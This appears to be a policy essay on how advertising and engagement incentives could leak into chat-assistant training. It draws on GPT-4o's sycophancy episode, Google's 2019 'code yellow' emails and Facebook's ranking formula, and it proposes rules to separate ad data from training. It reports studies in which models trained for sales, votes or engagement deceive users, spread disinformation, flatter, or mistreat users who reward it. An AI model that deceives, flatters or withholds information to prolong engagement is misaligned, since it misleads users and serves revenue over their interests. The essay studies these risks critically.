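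A December 2025 Wall Street Journal report, reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), described the training in more detail. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better. OpenAI collected millions of these choices a day and trained GPT-4o on them, a method staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. These choices are a different signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in OpenAI's account, though both measure what users like in the moment.

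People who had worked on the model told the Journal that early versions with a lot of this training were not much better at science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers. Use of ChatGPT also rose, and one person called the increase in daily users a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that relying too heavily on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates.

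In the December 2025 memo declaring a "code red", Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". OpenAI said it had by then adjusted its training to keep user feedback from counting too much, and that it balances this feedback with expert review and safety testing. These statements are compatible, since a company can use more feedback while guarding against it more carefully.

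The memo postponed the ads, so it can't be read as a plan to raise ad income. But two months later OpenAI began selling ads in a product whose models it already trained on user reactions and, according to the Times, compared by how often users returned. If the company ever wanted to train models for ad income, it would only need to change the weight it gave to measures it already collected.

The Times also describes research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may simply use it more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. The correlation still affects what a usage signal rewards, because the heaviest users influence the signal most and seem to include many of the people who are doing badly. If every message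 counts equally, someone who sends 200 a day has 40 times as much influence as someone who sends five.

### Training for sales, votes and warmth

Sales are more closely related to advertising income than approval is. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized language models to win over simulated audiences in three kinds of competition and measured how often the models misbehaved.

| Task | Gain in success | Rise in misbehaviour |
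|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The misbehaviour appeared even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. In each case it grew by a larger percentage than their success did. That comparison can mislead, because a percentage rise depends on the starting point. Disinformation that nearly triples could go from 1% of posts to 3%, or from 20% to 58%.

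The experiment bears on the most direct route, in which income or engagement is part of the training reward. But chat assistants don't usually write sales pitches, and deception that helps sell a stain remover might not help in an answer about how to use vinegar. The closest match is an assistant that learns to place ads in its replies, like Alibaba's research prototypes. For an assistant whose ads are separate from its replies, the social media result is more relevant, because engagement brings in money for both.

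Selecting for engagement could also reduce accuracy indirectly. If people return more often to a friendly assistant, a company that selects for return visits will tend to get a friendlier one. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested how friendliness affects a model's answers. They took 1,617 real conversations, rewrote the assistant's replies in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

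The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on every set of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. The range in the researchers' summary is 10 to 30 points, much higher than this average. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

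Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether the retraining itself had damaged the models. They trained two of the five on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, and errors rose by at most 3 points and in some cases fell by as much as 13. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly stayed the same. The added errors therefore seem to come from warmth. A system prompt that asked for warmth had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect, so product settings could cause some of the same errors without retraining.

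This study supports the claim that warmth leads to errors, but it did not measure engagement, so it leaves open whether selecting for engagement leads to warmth. The GPT-4o episode suggests that it can. The warm models' replies were shorter than the original models' replies, averaging 734 characters against 877, so an assistant can become friendlier without giving advertisers longer replies to place ads beside.

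### Evidence that points the other way

Rewarding a model for replies that users like doesn't always make it clingy. Training Meta AI on heart reactions made it ask fewer follow-up questions. At Chai, avoiding replies that users were likely to want replaced raised retention more than choosing replies by whether users were predicted to write again. A model that wastes people's time may drive them away, and a company can detect this if it measures return visits over a long enough period.

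Users can also push back. OpenAI withdrew HH within days after people complained loudly about the flattery. But the complaints protected users only from obvious behaviour. OpenAI then restored the late March version, which Altman had also described as too sycophantic, because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Users would be much less likely to complain about an unnecessary question at the end of an answer about rugs.

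In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable. The American child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. A company that cared only about engagement would probably not have made this change.

But many users disliked GPT-5's colder tone, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI says it pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. This happened before the company sold ads, which suggests that subscriptions and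 competition can create much of the pressure for engagement by themselves.

### ChatGPT use after the ads began

Digiday's *Why OpenAI's ad business is still a work in progress* cites estimates from Apptopia, a firm that tracks app use, that time per daily user on ChatGPT was broadly stable in the first weeks after ads launched in February 2026. It then fell 18.3%, from 25.2 minutes a day on 2 March to 20.6 on 11 May. Among the most active tenth of users, it fell 14.5%. If ads had led OpenAI to make ChatGPT more engaging, time spent might have been expected to rise.

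These figures are evidence against the idea that ads quickly made the assistant much more absorbing, but they don't establish much else. Digiday doesn't claim that the ads caused the drop. People may have found the ads annoying, which would reduce use without any change to the answer model. ChatGPT was also struggling to grow before the ads arrived. It had missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

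Average minutes per user can also fall if many new people join and use ChatGPT only briefly each day, even when nobody changes their habits. The figure for the most active tenth doesn't fully rule this out, because that group grows with the user base and then includes people who use the product less. Many of the users counted may have seen no ads, since Plus and Pro subscribers were exempt and the test covered only the United States until late March.

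Minutes spent in the app are a poor measure of a model's engagement habits, because a faster model gives the same answers in less time. OpenAI's March update to reduce teaser-style endings, which are one such habit, also fell within the period Apptopia measured. Fewer teasers could mean fewer follow-up messages and less time in the app, which might explain part of the drop.

The fall in use could also mask an increase caused by a more engaging model. If use would otherwise have dropped to 19 minutes and a more engaging model raised it by 8%, the result would be about 20.5 minutes, almost exactly Apptopia's estimate. Researchers would have to compare the replies themselves to separate these explanations, for example by counting how often ChatGPT held back part of an answer before and after February 2026. None of the studies discussed here makes that comparison for any deployed assistant.

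## Have companies kept advertising targets away from product decisions before?

In 1998, while building Google at Stanford, Sergey Brin and Larry Page wrote that ad-funded search engines would inherently favour advertisers over users. They added that the better a search engine became, the fewer ads people would need to find what they wanted.

Google went on to sell ads, but it did not let advertisers pay for a higher place in the ordinary results. In 2015, according to Search Engine Journal, Google's John Mueller said the search team was kept separate from the ads team. The dispute that reached the search team in 2019 was about how many searches people made, not about advertisers buying results.

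### Google runs short of searches

The dispute is known from internal emails that the US government used as evidence in its search monopoly case against Google. Google's income from search ads is the number of searches multiplied by the income from each. The ads team worked on raising income per search, which it tracked as RPM, and by November 2018 this was getting harder. The internal paper *Why Leaning on AQ to deliver +20% LongTerm-Rasta RPM* warned that Google relied on a single team for most of a 20% RPM growth goal that the team probably couldn't meet.

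When RPM grows too slowly to meet a revenue target, the number of queries has to grow too. If a hypothetical plan calls for 20% more revenue and RPM rises by only 12%, queries must grow by about 7% (1.20 ÷ 1.12).

On 1 February 2019, finance staff asked the search team to raise its targets for daily desktop users in the United States and Germany by about three million in all. One of them worried how it would look if the search target were lower than the revenue plan required. Ben Gomes was head of search, Nick Fox was its head of product and Shashi Thakur led much of its engineering. They argued about such requests for the next five days in an email thread, *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, Fox and Thakur, 2019).

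Thakur refused to commit to a precise number of users because nothing in the product let him control it. He added that Google's founders had separated search from ads for a good reason. Fox compared Google to a factory where the ads team was responsible for the price of the goods and the search team for the quantity. The ads team thought search wasn't doing enough to increase the quantity. Fox agreed, but thought search was right not to make that its goal.

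Thakur explained the conflict by comparing search to a shopping mall, where each product a shopper looks at is a query and each purchase is an ad click. His team wanted to make visits more efficient, so that people would look at fewer products per visit but come back more often. The team couldn't optimize closely for queries without giving up that work.

Google's draft goals for 2019 nevertheless included a 2% rise in commercial queries. A witness told the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2023) that a commercial query is typically one that an advertiser is willing to pay for. An executive asked the team to remove the number from the company-wide goals because she feared that a leak would raise investors' expectations. Thakur still wanted an internal goal for query growth. Fox suggested that changes that reduced queries by making search more efficient need not count against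 the goal. Such changes would still not have counted toward it.

On 5 February the ads team declared a "code yellow", Google's term for an urgent problem, because search revenue was likely to miss its quarterly forecast. In the announcement, part of the email chain *Search revenue code yellow* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019), the ads executive Jerry Dischler blamed slow query growth, late launches of revenue-raising changes and weak demand from some advertisers. He asked Google's search and Chrome browser teams to investigate the query growth urgently. He also wrote that Google prided itself on not asking its teams to worry about revenue, and told the recipients to keep the message to themselves.

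Gomes wrote the next morning that search was "getting too close to the money". He was willing to help investigate lost queries but not lost revenue, a distinction that is hard to maintain when losing queries also means losing revenue.

### What the teams did about it

The code yellow ended after seven weeks, when the ads team had met its criteria. Prabhakar Raghavan, who then ran ads, credited "heroic RPM engineering" but told Gomes that queries were still weak and that the full-year plan would need "drastic steps" to increase them. Gomes drafted an annoyed reply saying that search could easily increase queries for a while by making the product worse, for example by turning off spelling correction or ranking improvements, according to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023).

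In court, a government lawyer read out a less obvious warning from the same draft. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Gomes confirms having written that queries would have "a subtly bad effect as a launch metric", even if the team decided against the bad things. A launch metric is a figure that a team checks before releasing a change.

Suppose a search team can launch either of two equally useful changes. One answers more questions directly on the results page and reduces queries by 1%, while the other suggests related searches and increases them by 1%. If more queries count in favor of a launch, the suggestions are more likely to ship. After fifty such choices, people may be making many more searches than they need to, even though no single change made the product worse.

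Chrome's managers faced a similar choice in the spring. Seven months earlier, they had released a change to the browser's address bar that reduced the number of searches. They discussed undoing it in an email thread that ends with Dischler (2019), *Important SQV Update*. Anil Sabharwal, the head of Chrome, objected that everyone involved agreed undoing it would make the browser worse for users. He offered other changes that would increase searches, two of which were about to go live. But he also wrote that, in hindsight, they probably wouldn't have released the original change until they could balance it with others.

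Dischler replied on 3 May that the ads team couldn't reach its quarterly target alone and needed more queries from Chrome as soon as possible. He asked whether they should reconsider undoing the change, or whether Chrome could make quick adjustments such as adding space around the search box on a new tab. He said the search team was already helping to bring forward a new mobile layout that would raise revenue considerably. He didn't want staff told they were doing any of this because ads needed the money.

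The emails end without a decision on the address bar. They are still stronger evidence that the shortfall affected the product than Gomes's complaints are, because they describe actual releases. Chrome's new suggestions may well have been useful, but the revenue plan helped determine which useful changes people got and when.

Google's search and ads teams eventually agreed to replace query counts with a measure called "semantic user needs", which groups similar queries from one visit. Searching for "costume" and then "Halloween costume" counts as one need. This removes much of the reward for making people search again. But the measure can still track revenue closely. A government lawyer suggested in court that needs involving only one or two queries accounted for 78% of Google's revenue, though Gomes said he wouldn't know.

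### Google's reply

Gomes, testifying for Google, disputed the government's reading of his emails. He said he had written "too close to the money" at six in the morning, frustrated by an argument about one goal. He said he would never have turned off spelling correction, and he believed he hadn't sent the draft that mentioned it. In his view, the ads team also wanted to keep users for the long run, so the two teams had the same incentives and disagreed only about how to measure growth. A Google spokesperson said the company's ads and ad systems do not affect the ordinary search results, The Star reported.

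Much of this is compatible with the emails. In court, Gomes defined the division between the teams narrowly, as a rule that spending on ads can't affect a site's ranking. Nobody in the emails proposes breaking that rule, but it doesn't stop the ads team from asking for more queries. In August 2024 the judge found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, but he didn't have to decide whether the code yellow had made search worse, because the case was about competition.

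Gomes left his post in 2020 and Raghavan took over search. The emails from 2019 don't establish why Google made the change, so they aren't enough to show that it was a victory for the ads side.

### Facebook scores comments and reshares

Facebook chose its own measure of usage and presented it as good for users. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends, over videos and articles that people passively watch or read, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Later that month he told investors that showing fewer viral videos had already reduced use by about 50 million hours a day.

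The Wall Street Journal reported another motive in September 2021, using documents that the former employee Frances Haugen had copied. People had been commenting and posting less, which worried the company because the feed depends on what users put into it. Its new formula predicted how people would respond to a post and gave each kind of response a number of points:

| Response to a post | Points |
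|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Substantial comment, or reshare with added text | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points for how closely the people involved were connected. Before that adjustment, a holiday photo that gets 100 likes scores 100. A political post that gets 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and 10 long comments from people arguing scores 370 (20 + 50 + 300). The formula scores arguments and friendly conversations the same way, so it doesn't favour anger itself, but arguments produce a lot of comments.

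According to the Journal, Facebook's own researchers reported harmful effects, finding that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they now attacked opponents more because such posts did better. One party in Poland estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%. The parties' accounts are not experimental evidence, and parties have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own tone.

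To benefit users, Facebook staff proposed to stop boosting posts that the system expected people to reshare widely. The company did this for political and health content in 2020, but an internal memo said that Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the change if it meant a significant loss of meaningful social interactions, the metric that was supposed to represent users' well-being.

Facebook replied that a change in ranking had not caused the world's divisions, which in many countries were older than the company. Zuckerberg also argued that advertisers don't want their ads beside angry posts, and that a company interested only in profit wouldn't have accepted the drop in time spent. That drop is good evidence against the simplest charge, that Facebook made the change to sell more ads. But Facebook may still have accepted less time spent in the short term to keep people posting, which its advertising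 business also needs.

### A figure that stands for two things

Ads managers at Google asked the search team for more queries, not for favours to any advertiser. The search team also wanted more queries, since people tend to return to a search engine that works. At Facebook, comments could similarly be a sign that people liked the product as well as a help to revenue. A company can keep bids, advertisers' names and revenue figures away from its product teams and still give them a target that helps meet its revenue plan, because the target is also a plausible measure of whether people like the product.

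Messages and return visits can play this part in a chat assistant. In the most ordinary case of the route through company targets, a manager asks for 5% more daily users, and the engineers can't tell from the request whether it comes from concern for users or from a gap in the ad budget.

Google's replacement for queries suggests a partial remedy, which is for an assistant company to count the tasks people bring instead of their messages. If ChatGPT left the warning about wine stains out of its first answer and the user had to ask for it, that would take two messages but count as one task. If ChatGPT then offered to plan a dinner party and the user accepted, that would count as a second task, so the company would still have some reason to make offers. The company would also need to check whether the assistant had completed each task, because the count doesn't show that.

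### How well the comparison fits chat assistants

Chat replies cost more to produce than search results, so a company has less reason to push for longer chats in general than Google had to push for more searches. The comparison with Google's goal for commercial queries still holds, because that goal counted only searches that advertisers tend to want. The equivalent for an assistant would be a target for the number of turns that can carry ads.

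Subscriptions also help, because a company with other income can more easily tolerate a bad quarter for ads. But Google's code yellow began when it fell short of a forecast, even though its ads were already enormously profitable. In August OpenAI was also far from its ad income target for the year, but a company with unsold ad space can close such a gap by finding advertisers. Google's ads team thought the main constraint was the number of queries.

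OpenAI's public promises are more specific than Google's rule about ranking, which should make it easier for an employee to refuse a request. Sabharwal had no such promise to cite, but he did have a particular change to the address bar. His team could test with and without it, and users noticed when it disappeared. Facebook's staff could also argue about something specific, a weight in a formula, and in 2020 the company reduced the weight of the angry reaction to zero, as the Washington Post later reported.

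An assistant's tendency to withhold information is spread across billions of numbers inside the model, so engineers cannot find it there and switch it off. The reward weights and test results that produced the tendency are easier to examine, if the company keeps them. But someone has to suspect the tendency first, and OpenAI had trouble tracing even its models' frequent mentions of goblins to their source.

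Outsiders learned of the code yellow only when the emails came up in court, more than four and a half years after Dischler declared it. The Journal reported on Facebook's formula more than three and a half years after the change. There is no public evidence that ad targets have affected ChatGPT's training, but ChatGPT has carried ads only since February 2026, and such evidence would probably not have appeared yet even if they had.

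## What do companies promise, and what would separating ads from training require?

*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), a post by the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo, lists five principles for advertising. OpenAI published it on 16 January, more than three weeks before ChatGPT showed its first ad. None of the principles mentions training data, reward signals or release decisions.

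| Promise | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mission alignment: advertising always supports OpenAI's aim of making AI benefit everyone | The reason for selling ads | How much income that aim requires |
| Answer independence: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" | Replies | Whether ad income affects the training of the model that writes them |
| Answer independence: OpenAI optimizes answers for what helps the user most | The aim of training | How OpenAI measures helpfulness, and whether return visits count |
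| Conversation privacy: advertisers don't see chats, and OpenAI doesn't sell them user data | What advertisers receive | What OpenAI itself does with chats and ad clicks |
| Choice and control: users can turn off personalization, clear their ad data and always find some way to avoid ads | The ads on the screen | The answer model, which may be the same with or without ads |
| Long-term value: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" | Minutes | Return visits, messages, the number of users and ad income per message |
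| Long-term value: user trust and experience come before revenue | Conflicts that staff notice | Changes that raise income without a measurable loss of trust |

The promise about answers has a narrow meaning and a broad one. In the narrow sense, called serving-time separation, the ad system can't change a reply while the answer model is writing it. OpenAI's design fits this sense because its ad system is separate. In the broad sense, called training-time separation, ad data and revenue figures also play no part in training, tuning or selecting the answer model. Simo leans towards the broad sense when introducing the principles, telling users that responses are driven by usefulness and "never" by advertising. But OpenAI's later explanations are about labels, placement and how it picks an ad. If the answer model had learned to leave the warning about wine stains out of its first answer because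 longer chats earn more, OpenAI could still say, in the narrow sense, that no ad had influenced that answer.

It also matters who is giving the answer. In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let people click a business's ad and then talk to its agent (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). Someone with a stained rug could click on a carpet cleaner's ad and ask the company's agent what to do. OpenAI would presumably not count the agent's reply as one of ChatGPT's answers, but a user who never left the app might.

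### Time spent and return visits

The promise about time spent addresses engagement most directly. It applies to all of OpenAI, so it should cover system prompts and release decisions as well as training. But it is only about time spent, so OpenAI could choose a model because more people came back the next day and still keep the promise, even if those people also spent more time in ChatGPT.

This gap matters because OpenAI does look at return visits. It published a post on what it optimizes ChatGPT for, and press accounts of the post emphasize different measures. TMCnet's *OpenAI Clarifies ChatGPT's Goal* reports that OpenAI judges success by whether users learned something, solved a problem or finished a task. 9to5Mac's account says it measures return visits. A company can easily count return visits for a billion people, but it often has to guess whether someone solved their problem.

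OpenAI has also repeated its promise about time spent less often than its other promises. When the test began in February, OpenAI said it was putting its earlier principles into practice, but it left this promise out when it restated them. Its list of what "will always remain true" contained independent answers, private conversations and user control. The omission doesn't withdraw the promise about time, but OpenAI hasn't called it permanent.

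A January column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argued that this promise would be harder to keep than the ones about labelling and data. Meta's business survived Apple's 2021 decision to let people block tracking on its devices, partly because Meta used AI models to place ads with less data. An advertising company can therefore make up for losing some data. It's harder to make up for people using the product less, because that leaves less ad space to sell.

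### What OpenAI is inviting others to check

On 5 October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) included a section headed "Building confidence in alignment with our Ads Principles". The measures OpenAI announced concern where ads appear, although the heading suggests a check on all five principles. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company is developing pilots with DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS), two firms that tell advertisers what their ads appear next to.

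The firms will test how OpenAI applies its brand safety standards in a controlled environment, without access to real chats, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Linking Visual Ads With ChatGPT Images* (2026). IAS says it already provides reports to selected advertisers. Rijo (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot* that IAS hasn't explained whether it gets data from OpenAI, runs its own code or samples conversations.

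These pilots could give a carpet cleaner assurance that its ad won't appear beside a conversation about self-harm, but they wouldn't show the rug owner whether the answer was complete. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that either firm will examine training.

### Anthropic's case for having no ads

Anthropic argues that ads create an incentive to increase engagement even if they are separate from replies. It adds that developers don't fully understand how the goals they set for a model turn into particular behaviours, so an ad incentive could have unpredictable effects. It also argues that ad incentives tend to grow as companies build them into revenue targets and product plans, blurring boundaries that were once clear.

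There is good evidence that training rewards can have unpredictable effects. OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, and Meta AI learned to say goodbye because users gave it hearts when they were leaving. Neither case involved ads, and the same worry applies to any new reward, including one chosen by a company that sells only subscriptions.

Advertising in ChatGPT has grown. In January, OpenAI planned to put ads at the bottom of answers for logged-in adults in one country. Marketing Brew's *OpenAI rolls out new visual ad format, measurement tools for ChatGPT ads* reports that by October the company was testing several placements in some replies and accepting more advertisers from regulated industries as it moved towards a stock market listing. Growth is normal for any successful new business, and OpenAI hasn't been shown to have put paid words into ChatGPT's own replies.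 Sponsored Agents come closest to blurring the line between ads and those replies.

The incentive to increase use may be growing too. Advertisers complained in October that ChatGPT had too little ad space for the money they wanted to spend, according to Digiday's *OpenAI moves to make ChatGPT ads more measurable*. OpenAI has also had space it couldn't sell, so the shortage may affect only the subjects and countries that advertisers want most, where one more message suitable for an ad is worth money.

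Anthropic goes too far when it says Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer. Subscriptions reward return visits too, and Anthropic doesn't say in its post whether it uses return visits to choose its models. It also wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings from start to finish. It promises that users, not advertisers, will initiate these, but doesn't say whether it would take a fee from the seller. A fee could recreate a problem Anthropic describes, in which a user mentions trouble sleeping and the assistant has a reason to look for something to sell.

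Anthropic also leaves itself room to change course, promising only to be open about its reasons. Tangermann recalls in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that Altman had called ads a "last resort". OpenAI held that position for about two years.

### Hitzig's resignation and her alternatives

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models, resigned the week its ads test began. She explained why in a New York Times essay that DT Next republished. She doesn't consider ads immoral, and she expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles. But she worried that later ones wouldn't, because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

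She compares OpenAI with Facebook, which promised its users a vote on policy changes and later abolished the votes. This one example shows that a company can gradually abandon such a promise, but not how likely OpenAI is to do the same.

Hitzig also writes that OpenAI reportedly already optimizes for daily active users, probably by encouraging the model to flatter people. The New York Times reporting described earlier supports part of this, since return visits counted in favour of the HH version of GPT-4o. But the reporters didn't show that anyone had made that version flattering on purpose, and ChatGPT had no ads at the time.

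Hitzig takes OpenAI's principle to forbid optimizing engagement *solely* to generate ad revenue, but Simo's sentence about time spent has no such qualification. If OpenAI's staff understand the principle as Hitzig does, it would allow a team to pursue engagement whenever the team also has another reason, as teams almost always do.

Hitzig proposes three ways to fund or govern free access:

- **A surcharge on business customers.** Companies that use AI for work people once did would pay extra to fund free access, much as American telecom carriers pay into a fund for rural and low-income customers. A free user's messages would then earn nothing, so the company would have no ad income to gain from prolonging the chat. But it would have a reason to limit free use, since each message would still cost money. A company that introduced the surcharge alone could also lose customers to cheaper rivals.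 The telecom fund avoids this because every carrier has to contribute.
- **Ads under a board with binding powers.** Independent experts and users' representatives would decide which conversations the company could use for targeting, what counts as a major policy change and what to tell users. Such a board might stop OpenAI from quietly dropping the promise about time spent. To prevent a hidden engagement incentive, it would also need authority over training and releases, which Hitzig doesn't include.
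- **A trust or cooperative that controls users' data.** In the Swiss cooperative MIDATA, members decide case by case whether to share their health data with researchers. Users of an assistant could similarly refuse to let the company use their chats for ads or training. But the company could still choose between models by counting how many people came back, without reading a single chat.

### OpenAI's answer

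OpenAI says ads cover the cost of ChatGPT for people who can't or won't pay for it. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in Davos that its mission was not for "humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). AIChief reported that Altman, answering Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, claimed that more people use ChatGPT for free in Texas than use Claude in the United States.

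In August, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in money at a pace of $1 billion a year, or about $2.7 million a day. An advertising executive told Digiday that ChatGPT gets about 2.5 billion prompts a day, so the average prompt earned roughly a tenth of a cent. That average includes prompts from subscribers and from countries that had no ads at the time, so prompts from people who could see ads earned more. OpenAI doesn't publish what a free reply costs, but a tenth of a cent could plausibly cover a useful part of it.

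The argument from access therefore has some force as a reason for OpenAI to sell ads, but it gives no reason to let ad figures into training. A company could spend ad money on free access and still keep ad figures out of training. The argument can even weaken the other principles. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* reports that Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice-president of monetization, said the mission "actually requires" an ad business. If so, staff can defend almost any increase in ad income as serving the mission.

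OpenAI also says that trust comes first. Shomair ranks user trust above value to users, and both above value to advertisers. He said OpenAI had turned down requests from its advertising partners, but gave no examples. His colleague Samantha Jacobson said OpenAI would protect trust even if that cost it revenue, according to Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers*. Digiday was sceptical because Facebook and Google had made similar pledges, and it expected the test to come when OpenAI's $2.5 billion revenue target gets harder to reach.

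Refusing partners' requests partly protects against advertisers who want to buy influence over answers. It protects less against engagement incentives, because the rug answer could end with a teaser without any advertiser asking for one. Shomair also believes that if OpenAI gets trust and user value right, value to advertisers will follow. That may often be true, but the ranking only matters when a change would increase income and reduce trust, and it can only help once someone notices the loss of trust.

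### A rule for each route

Keeping ads separate from training requires a rule for each of the six routes by which revenue could influence the model. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* proposes that regulators require strict separation between the teams that optimize ads and the teams that train models to behave as intended. This would help, but separate teams can still share data, models and measures of success.

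| Route | Rule |
|---|---|
| A term in the reward | No reward uses ad clicks, ad income or predictions of them, and developers screen reward models for engagement features |
| User feedback | Developers screen the reward models trained on it in the same way, and collect it from users who see no ads |
| Release selection | Reviewers see no revenue figures and compare versions among users who see no ads |
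| Product settings | Changes to system prompts, memory and suggestions go through the same review |
| Shared data or weights | No ad-derived labels or logs enter the training data, and nothing passes back from ad models |
| Company targets | People who train, select or configure the answer model have no goals or bonuses tied to ad income |

### Keeping out ad data and ad models

A ban on training the answer model on ad data would have to cover clicks, purchases, dismissed ads and the search queries that the ad system writes. It should also cover conversations with Sponsored Agents, which would otherwise give the answer model examples of a business selling to a customer. Advertisers can already tell OpenAI about purchases that follow a click, and OpenAI says these signals help it build better optimization systems. That is ordinary for an ad system, but the ban would stop OpenAI from using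 the same signals to train the answer model on which replies lead to sales.

Ordinary chats in which an ad appeared are the difficult part. A user might ask whether the carpet cleaner in the ad is any good, and the rest of the conversation would then be partly a response to advertising. The company could exclude every conversation that contains an ad. But if 5% of turns carry an ad, as in the earlier example, and ads appear independently, that would exclude about a third of eight-turn conversations (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%). Most of the lost conversations would be about things people want to buy, so the model might get worse at shopping advice. Excluding only the turns after an ad would save some of this data.

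The rule could fail through relabelling. Suppose the ad team uses ad clicks to train a classifier that finds conversations with "commercial intent", and another team later uses it to choose training examples because it's good at spotting what people want. Information from the clicks then reaches the answer model, even though nobody copied the click data itself. To prevent this, the company would need to record the source of each label as well as the source of each conversation.

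A clear public rule might also help OpenAI sell ads. Digiday's *OpenAI’s measurement gaps are keeping ChatGPT ads budgets at test level* reports that many advertisers' lawyers refuse OpenAI's tracking terms, partly because they are uneasy about what the company might do with customer data. Some agency executives wondered whether marketers were confusing conversion tracking with training models on their data. OpenAI told one agency that it doesn't accept changes to the terms, so an advertiser who wants a no-training clause probably can't negotiate one.

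The ad team should be allowed to copy the answer model's weights and train the copy for ads, but nothing learned from ad results should get back into the answer model. OpenAI already uses a separate custom model to find ads, which is a good start. This separation would duplicate work, because if the ad model got better at understanding a vague request such as "cheaper ones", the assistant would have to be improved separately. The most likely failure is that someone uses the ad model to write or grade training examples for the answer model, which could pass on the ad model's tendencies without copying any weights.

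### Screening the rewards

A company can easily forbid rewarding a model for ad income or for making another message more likely. It's harder to detect when a reward model has learned to favor engagement from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or annotators' choices. Developers can test for this by adding a closing offer of more help to copies of thousands of replies and comparing their scores with those of the originals. They can run the same test with copies that withhold details, add length or name products.

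The tolerance has to be small. In the earlier formula, a bonus of d multiplies the odds of a habit by exp(d ÷ b). To keep training from raising those odds by more than 20%, the bonus must stay below

b × ln(1.2) ≈ 0.009 when b = 0.05.

The share of replies with an offer would then rise from 10% to no more than about 12%. A bonus of 0.009 corresponds to annotators preferring the reply with the offer 50.2% of the time. Distinguishing that from an even split would take nearly 200,000 human comparisons. Developers can measure such a small difference much more cheaply in a reward model, because they can score as many pairs as they like without paying annotators.

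Screening has a drawback because some of these features are good for users. If developers remove every preference for offers at the end of a reply, the assistant may stop mentioning survival rates to someone facing heart surgery. Developers should stop rewarding the assistant for withholding the warning about wine stains and keep rewarding it for offering something extra, but to do this they have to judge what belonged in the first answer.

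The screen will also miss anything nobody thought to test, as OpenAI's did with goblins. And an average over all conversations can hide a preference that applies to only a few. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model mistreated the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so and behaved well with the rest. Developers would have to run the screen separately for different kinds of users and conversations.

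### Releases without revenue figures

If the people who choose between candidate models can't see ad income, they can't favor a model because it steers people towards products. But the company then risks releasing a model that earns less and finding out only afterwards. At August's rate of ad income, a 3% drop would cost OpenAI $30 million a year.

That discovery is also what would most easily undermine the rule. The finance team will notice the drop, and somebody will ask whether the new model is worth keeping, much as Google's ads team asked Chrome to undo its change to the address bar. The rule therefore has to cover decisions to withdraw or modify a model after release.

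OpenAI's organization makes this more difficult. Leathern's *OpenAI and the (Ads) Lessons of Social Media* notes that OpenAI's purchase of the testing company Statsig also brought in Vijaye Raji, who became chief technology officer for applications and reported to Simo. When the trade publication Adweek later asked whether advertisers would get reports on the prompts behind their ads, Raji replied that they shouldn't expect them, according to Search Engine Journal. If the same executives oversee the product and its ads, hiding a figure from the engineers who run the tests won't hide it from the people who can overrule those engineers. None of this is evidence that ad income affects release decisions.

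The same review should apply to system prompts, memory and suggested questions. This would slow down changes that a team can now make overnight, including urgent ones. OpenAI, for example, edited the system prompt late on a Sunday in April 2025 to limit GPT-4o's flattery. Teams could be allowed to make urgent fixes like this first and have them reviewed afterwards. They could abuse this exception, so the company should count how often they use it.

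### Users who see no ads

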